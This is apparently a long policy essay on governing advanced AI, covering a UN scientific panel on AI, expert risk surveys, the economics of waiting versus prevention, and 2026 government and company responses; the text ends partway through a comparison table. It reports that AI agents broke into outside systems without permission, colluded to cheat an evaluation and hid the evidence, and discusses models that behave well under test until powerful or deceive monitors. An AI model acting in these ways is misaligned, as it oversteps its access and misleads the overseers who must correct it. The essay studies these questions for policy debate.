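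The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, and two are American and two are Chinese (AP (2026)). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Bengio also chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, so governments that consider him alarmist have a reason to discount both bodies.

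The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, less than five months after its appointment. Members had to agree broadly with the text, but not with every point. The panel describes the evidence dilemma and warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

| Body | Who writes | Do governments approve the text? | How often |
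|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of volunteers per report | Yes, the summary line by line | Every 5–7 years |
| Ozone panels | A few hundred experts | No | At least every 4 years |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | No | About yearly, with updates |
| UN panel on AI | 40 members | No | Yearly, with briefs |

The AI bodies can publish quickly because they don't need government approval, but no government has committed to their findings. The UN panel's survival also depends on politics. Its secretariat must work within the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, before the first members finish serving. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian proposal to support the panel and the UN's yearly conference on governing AI (РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил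 российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026)). The vote was only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the European Union and the United States both objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). EU countries had voted for the panel in February, so they were probably objecting to this resolution rather than to the panel.

### How far do AI researchers disagree?

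There is no consensus on catastrophic risk from AI comparable to the one on climate change. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5%. When the question named failure to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and the survey predates the most capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

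The disagreement also persists after long debate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and 80 experts on various risks. They debated for months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning, but neither group changed the other's views much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

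Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about the field's basic ideas. Only 21% of all those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. People who already fear a danger are more likely to read about it, so this does not show that the worried experts are right.

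The UN panel has tried to separate what scientists know from what they suspect. At an event in New York on 21 September, Bengio said that experts disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence, and warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said that investing in fear was not very helpful. Her employer would bear some of the cost of strict rules, although panel members must disclose such interests.

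Governments can act on a danger even when there is wide disagreement about its size. They agreed to protect the ozone layer even though official estimates of the eventual loss had recently changed a great deal. But ozone scientists mostly agreed on how the harm would occur, whereas many AI researchers doubt that an AI would pursue harmful goals of its own at all. Reaching agreement among them would take evidence about whether AIs do this.

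### Can a yearly report keep up?

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long in the year between two reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would become more than a thousand times as long, even at the slower rate. A yearly report is also several months out of date when it appears, because its writers need time to collect and review the evidence.

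Thematic briefs are quicker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. The UN panel published a brief about the incident roughly two months later, on 21 September. The panel concluded that the agents had worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them (Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). It also warned that safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

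Two months is very fast for an official scientific body, and would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting several years. The panel's access to information is a more serious limit. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, and it has no power to inspect a company's models or demand its records. It could assess the Hugging Face incident only because the break-in had become public. The ozone scientists could measure chlorine in the air whether or not the manufacturers cooperated, but much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems is held only by the companies that build them.

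## When is it safe to wait and adapt, and when must harm be prevented in advance?

Governments that lack good evidence about a danger can act on forecasts, or wait until harm appears and then respond. Waiting can be reasonable when a harm would cost less to repair than to prevent, but some harms cannot be repaired.

### The case for learning from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for responding to harm after it happens. He distinguished anticipation, preventing particular dangers before they do damage, from resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. A stockpile of vaccine against one expected flu virus is anticipation, and a factory that can quickly make vaccine against any new virus is resilience. Both have to exist before the outbreak, but only the stockpile becomes worthless if the forecast is wrong.

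In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky argued against requiring a guarantee of safety before people try anything new. He thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement, because first models are usually unreliable and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. He also argued that people can imagine endless dangers, far more than have occurred, and that guarding against all of them would cost so much that only large organisations could afford it. These organisations would tend to respond to danger in the same way, and so make the same mistakes.

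Wildavsky still wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had been close to dominating the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one fails. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better.

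The swine flu vaccination of 1976 supports the case for waiting and adapting, since it protected nobody from a pandemic and harmed several hundred people. Leaded petrol is a counterexample, because the industry controlled the research and the error went uncorrected for fifty years. Trial and error also works only when people can survive the errors.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology also becomes harder to change while people wait to see what it does. The British writer David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but cannot predict its effects. By the time they can see the effects, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", a phrase quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). In 1908, for example, it would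 have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology over time, and those who benefit from it then resist controls.

The dilemma does not always hold in practice. William Clark foresaw the harm from leaded petrol while change was still easy, though officials could not tell whether he was right. Late change can also cost less than people expect, as it did with CFCs.

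Collingridge wanted governments to choose technologies that people could still change later, and whose faults would show quickly, rather than try to forecast better. By this reasoning, a country should prefer many small power stations to a few enormous ones that each take a decade to build, even if the large ones look slightly cheaper.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in separate work that year, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wild area. A government that preserves the area can still build on it later, so preservation has an extra benefit if the government may learn more about the area's value in the meantime. Economists call this benefit the quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained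 by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose a project earns 30 but has a 20% chance of also causing a loss of 100. Waiting one period costs 3 and reveals whether the project is harmful.

| | Going ahead now | Waiting, then deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse the harm | 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 | 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 21 |
| The owner can stop the project, ending up with a loss of 5 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 | 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 21 |

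In the first row, a government that thinks it must choose now or never will go ahead, because 10 is better than nothing. Waiting is worth more than twice as much, because the government can cancel the project if the news is bad. In the second row, the government does better by starting at once and stopping if something goes wrong. Waiting becomes the better choice again only if the government would lose more than 15 by stopping.

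The risk of irreversible harm does not always justify waiting. If the chance of harm were 3%, going ahead would yield 27 and waiting about 26. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the same point in *Quasi-Option Value*, defending the original argument. Ignoring the chance to learn biases a decision towards going ahead, but going ahead may still be right.

### What the example assumes

Above all, the example assumes that the government learns something by waiting. If it knows no more after the delay, it faces the same gamble and has lost 3, so waiting yields 7 instead of 21. If it has only some chance of learning the answer during the delay, waiting is worthwhile when that chance is above about 21%.

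The information must also come from outside the project, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, and then the chance to learn is a reason to do some drilling. How much drilling this justifies depends on how much one exploratory well reveals.

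The example also has a single decision-maker. If a rival will build the project anyway, one government may achieve nothing by waiting. The harm in the example doesn't grow during the delay, whereas real harms often do. People who want to postpone cuts in greenhouse gases sometimes appeal to the value of waiting, since money spent on needless cuts would be hard to recover. The OECD's chapter points out that warming is also irreversible and continues while they wait, so postponing the cuts is equivalent to going ahead with the risky project in the example.

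Few studies estimate how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries.

### Ice sheets and epidemics

The ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica hold enough water to raise sea levels by roughly ten metres. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some temperature the loss would continue even if warming stopped. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the most likely threshold for both ice sheets is about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of roughly 1–3°C.

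Waiting for the harm from melting ice sheets would be a poor strategy, because the sea would rise over centuries or millennia and most of the damage would come long after the threshold had passed. Scientists can learn about the ice from satellites and old sediments without melting it, so there is a strong case for holding emissions down while they do. The slow rise also leaves time to adapt by building sea walls or moving towns. Nils Bochow and colleagues found in 2023 that Greenland might keep most of its ice after a temporary overshoot if temperatures fell again within a few centuries.

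Pandemic deaths are irreversible in a different way, because the epidemic can still be slowed at any stage, and late action saves people who would have caught the disease afterwards. Delay is harmful, since infections can quadruple in a week, but a government also learns a lot in that week. It therefore makes sense to begin early with measures that officials can withdraw. An unnecessary two-week border closure is a nuisance, but it can be reversed, unlike the deaths caused by wrongly leaving the border open.

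In the 1976 vaccination campaign, officials could also have kept their options open by storing the vaccine until the virus returned, since they could throw away unused doses but could not undo an injection. Preparing clinics in advance would have shortened the delay that worried them.

### Adapting to AI

Most proposals for making advanced AI safe concern what companies build and who can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should also reduce the damage that a given AI ability does once people have it. They expect controls on developers to weaken as training becomes cheaper. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company offered to do it for a tenth of that.

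They divide the measures by when they take effect. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a firm's staff into revealing passwords. The firm can make the attempt harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. The table compares this with their example of losing control, in which institutions come to rely on AIs for decisions that people can no longer oversee.

| | Fraudulent emails | Loss of control |
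|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Hide staff contact details | Restrict automated decisions in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defend against the first harm | Train staff to recognise the emails | Require human approval and audit the AI's decisions |
| Remedy the effects | Keep false documents on the server to mislead thieves | Remove harmful AIs from important posts |

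Adaptation here means more than reacting to harm, because several of these measures have to be in place before anything goes wrong. The last remedy is the weakest because it assumes that people can still remove the AI, and in the worst cases they would have lost that power. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some dangers could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applies the idea to deliberate misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most advanced models are expensive at first, but models with the same abilities soon become cheap. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. If a leading model can help a beginner make a known virus, governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile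 protective equipment. Delaying the release of models that anyone can download would lengthen the buffer.

Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AIs that escape human control, because people have long experience of criminals using new tools but no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Even against misuse, few defences have a track record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested", though it considers procedures for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature.

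### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to build products and reorganise their work before a new ability makes much difference. That would leave time to notice failures and correct them. For example, after American share prices plunged within minutes in 2010, probably in part because of automated trading, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

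They also doubt that organisations would give great power to a system that misunderstood its instructions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, it would be shut down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They treat deception by AIs as an engineering problem, in which people have the advantage that they can examine a system's internal workings. They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk.

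Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation (limiting who can have powerful AI). One leaked model could defeat such limits, and if many services depended on a few approved models, a fault in one would affect them all. Wildavsky had the same worry about uniform responses. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging competition and releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

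*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents did the damage during internal testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployed AI. But the failure was limited and visible, and people could learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

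### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, the method of controlling it has to work the first time anyone relies on it, because if it failed, nobody would survive to try again. On this view, loss of control belongs in the first row of the worked example, with a far larger loss than 100.

Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, replied that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but not that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, developers can make their mistakes while they are still survivable. But success with weaker systems may be misleading if a stronger one can recognise a test and behave well until it has enough power.

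In the worked example, suppose that if the project turns out to be harmful, people might be able to stop it at a loss of 5, but otherwise suffer the full loss of 100. Going ahead is better than waiting only if the chance of stopping it at that smaller loss is above about 85%. If the full loss is 1,000, the chance has to be about 99%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this use of the example. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophes, and that estimates differ by orders of magnitude. As Wildavsky warned, the same arithmetic would also justify forbidding almost any new technology if the imagined loss were large enough. These are good reasons to distrust an exact figure. But a company that goes ahead is still betting that people could stop a harmful system, even if it doesn't estimate the odds.

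For a pause in AI development to be useful, researchers would also have to learn something during it. Much of what they know about AI systems comes from building and running them, so a pause is partly like the case of the oil well, where drilling provides the information. They could still study existing systems during a pause, and a small, closely supervised trial may work like a single exploratory well, if its results hold for larger systems.

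Rapid change would leave less time for any of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers AI that compresses a century of technical progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. The paper also disputes that everything depends on one attempt to control superintelligent AI. It expects many decisions that would be hard to reverse, including who controls the most powerful systems, and argues that people should prepare for these decisions by creating some of the institutions that will make them.

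People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on some preparations. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that governments now build the capacity to regulate advanced AI, because they don't yet know which rules they will need. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, whatever turns out to be true about superintelligence. But building resilience takes money and coordination across many agencies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call the American government's efforts so far "underwhelming" and warn that if it does not invest in resilience, it will have to use harsher measures that work less well.

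## What have governments and companies done with the warnings about AI so far?

Governments and companies have had several years to act on warnings about advanced AI. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett looked at the first responses and predicted that society would give the danger close to the attention it deserved.

### Barnett's forecast

Barnett was arguing against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Many stories about AI disaster assume that people outside the AI safety community will hardly react until it is too late. In one by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, AI systems do a series of alarming things, and the public forgets each one as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, found this implausible. He said that people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to worse, but that they would react differently to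 harm from a new technology that was getting more powerful every year.

By late 2023 prominent scientists had warned that AI could cause human extinction, Congress had held hearings, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, and President Joe Biden had issued an executive order about AI. AI had done little harm by then, so people were reacting mainly to what they expected it to do. Barnett thought this was strong evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky's older picture of a small team building a superhuman AI in a basement while the world ignored it.

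Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved. He argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that AI's abilities would grow visibly over years, so researchers could demonstrate failures in weaker systems first. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might place a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof.

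Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that governments would ever adopt tests that could withstand an AI trying to deceive its testers. Another critic thought the British summit had been a bad sign because a moratorium was never considered. He estimated that people were accepting about a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, at least a thousand times the risk they accept from nuclear power. Barnett saw no strong evidence that only a worldwide pause would be enough. He worried more about hasty rules like the 1998 American copyright law, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even if nobody copied anything unlawfully.

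One reader who agreed with Barnett said AI seemed to be an exception to the rule that issues get harder to act on once they become political, but it remained an exception for only about a year.

### Warnings and responses

The best-known warning of 2023 was a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

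In 2026 the warnings came from events as well as people. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, staff at AI companies wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an understanding among companies about the speed of development, and international cooperation.

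| Warning | Response | Lag | Does it bind anyone? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fall behind, September 2023 | 4 months | No | Yes, in February 2026 |
| Same | US executive order, October 2023 | 5 months | Yes | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Same | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 14 months | Yes | Partly; some duties postponed |
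| Same | California law signed, September 2025 | 28 months | Yes | No |
| Same | New York law takes effect, January 2027 | 43 months | Yes, from that date | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | About a month | No | Planned to last two weeks |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | White House accord, 29 September | About two months | No | No |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI, 25 September | 13 days | No | No |
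| Same | White House accord, 29 September | 17 days | No | No |
| Another OpenAI incident, 20 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause, by 25 September | Up to 5 days | No | OpenAI decides when it ends |

A short lag does not prove that the warning caused the response. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, although lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models afterward. The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case for concern to a wide audience in 2014, nine years before the first binding measure.

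Nearly all the fast responses were voluntary. Only Biden's executive order was both quick and binding, and a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. Laws took one to four years.

### Washington's reversals

Biden's order required companies that trained the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but it didn't require the models to pass the tests. Even so, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), it was the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the most advanced AI. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Japan Times (2025) noted that his administration had also greatly weakened the body that tested models, and that the international summits begun in Britain had dropped the word "safety" from their name.

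The US testing body still exists and is now called CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. One director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing safety reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

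Trump then partly reversed his policy. In June 2026, apparently because of the hacking abilities of new models, he ordered a scheme under which companies could give security agencies early access to them. The government got no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the details in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the scheme a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, although outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may treat a voluntary review as compulsory, but they cannot plan around rules they haven't seen, and the public cannot check whether officials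 apply them.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and submit to outside audits, with a committee of each company's board reviewing the results. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no formal means of enforcement and does not seem to apply to the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

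The accord now at least has deadlines. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) On 3 December the task force met the accord's signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Whether they meet these deadlines will be the first real evidence of whether the accord changes what companies do. However, the companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

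### China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, compared the channel to a nuclear hotline and quoted both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese statement uses the term "AI".

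In November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements from the meeting mentioned this. At a summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. An incident channel could still be useful in a crisis, but neither government has agreed to limit anything its companies build.

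### Laws that do bind

The EU has gone furthest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The EU also postponed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. That was a retreat, but it left in place the rules on the most powerful models, which matter most for a takeoff.

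In the United States, state governments acted on AI before the federal government did. By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Few of the resulting laws address catastrophic risks. Illinois, for example, regulates AI in hiring, according to the same paper.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a much milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law, which requires incident reports within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

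The California law already requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. But developers can only report deception they have noticed. The law does not specify how they should look for it, whereas Barnett's forecast was about rules that require them to look.

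### What the companies gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the best-known voluntary commitment in the industry. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is free riding again, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. Seven months later Amodei called for companies to slow down together, which is consistent with that reasoning. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. No company has yet agreed to a limit on how fast it develops its models.

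OpenAI slowed down after things went wrong. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would stop all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that it then shelved the public release of a new model, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These steps were a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, and OpenAI took them within weeks. But it alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough to start again.

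### Did the 2026 incidents work as warning shots?

The break-in at Hugging Face fits even the stricter definition of a warning shot, because it made many people in government more worried. AI was still near the top of the political agenda in December, whereas Hobbhahn imagined the public moving on within days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, opened an investigation of the leading AI companies, though Axios reported that this had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In November, members of both parties in the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus. Its work will include finding the causes of future incidents and advising Congress how to respond, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

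A policy was even ready. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Yet by December Congress had not passed it or any other general law on AI safety. Legislators had responded by writing stronger bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious:

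- **FRONTIER**, in a version revised by the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR** would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE** would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It is the only one with open support from both parties.

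All three would let the government block dangerous models. Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If it passed in the middle of 2027, which would be quick, its main rules would apply from early 2029. At the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, the software tasks that AI can complete would become 6 to 23 times as long over those 18 months. But SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, which would cover part of the gap.

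### Lobbying for rules and against them

AI companies have not publicly exaggerated the safety of their products or the doubts of scientists the way tobacco companies did. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. The companies have lobbied mostly over who makes the rules and how strict they are.

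Some companies have responded by opposing regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that wants more safeguards.

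Companies have also proposed rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, public reports and regular outside review of the largest developers. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No incident disclosed so far has done damage on that scale, so the government would have to base its case on a forecast.

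Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Whether federal law should do this, which lawyers call preemption, has been the main fight. Companies dislike following fifty sets of rules, but a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state ones would leave the public less protected than no federal law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Trump's allies had proposed. In September 2026 senators were still drafting a bill that would both let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

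The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects a different motive and has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic's bill would cover only very large developers, which weakens that suspicion in Anthropic's case, but a company can also benefit from rules because it helped write them.

### What the public wants

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then hardly changed for two years. By September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll reported by the Associated Press. The two questions differ, so the gap between 52% and 64% does not show a rise in concern.

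People cared more about AI in 2026. In one exit poll at November's congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. However, the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, and many people object to data centres because of their electricity bills. It probably overstates how many people voted out of fear that AI would escape human control.

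Those elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses from January, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, will sit in the House. Public pressure still leaves open what a law should contain. Some campaigners want to halt all work on the most advanced AI, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and the main bills' sponsors want supervised development.

### How the forecast is doing

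Barnett was right that humanity would pay attention. Voters, legislators and AI companies all reacted to dangers that had not yet killed anyone, and reacted more strongly as AI improved. Schubert's guess about how people would respond to an alarming incident has also held up well.

Barnett's expectation that rules would grow stricter as AI became more capable has been less accurate. In the United States, the most capable models of 2025 faced weaker federal rules than those of 2024. Biden's order, which was his main example of society waking up, lasted less than 15 months. Attention returned in 2026, but so far it has produced only an unenforceable accord, a review that outsiders cannot read, and proposed bills.

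Barnett's forecast about deception has eight years left. Trump could veto a strict law until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have about 259 and 56, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump might not veto the law, since he has already accepted more oversight than he wanted in January 2025, and a new president would still have six years before the forecast's deadline. But the law would also have to require a serious search for deception, and the body best placed to write the tests has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. The lower end of Barnett's range still looks reasonable, but 90% looks too high.

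## Do the past cases predict how warnings about AI will be used?

Barnett based his forecast on how people had reacted to AI, while the pessimists base theirs on how people reacted to other dangers. The pessimists' argument therefore works only if AI resembles those dangers in the ways that determine whether people act. The table compares the six main cases on seven features that writers have used to explain success or failure. The last row shows the time from a credible warning to a lasting, binding rule.

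| | Climate change | Pandemics | Ozone | Acid rain | Leaded petrol | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | High | Low before an outbreak, huge after | Low | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Number of producers | Very many | None | About two dozen | Hundreds of power plants | A handful | None |
| Available substitutes | Poor until recently | Not applicable | Ready for spray cans, unproven elsewhere | Cleaner coal, smoke-cleaning equipment | Several, from the start | Not applicable |
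| Gain from acting alone | Tiny for most countries | Considerable | Large for the United States | Small for Britain, large for the United States | Large | Large for a rich country |
| Organised opposition | Strong | None | Strong until 1986 | Strong | Strong | None |
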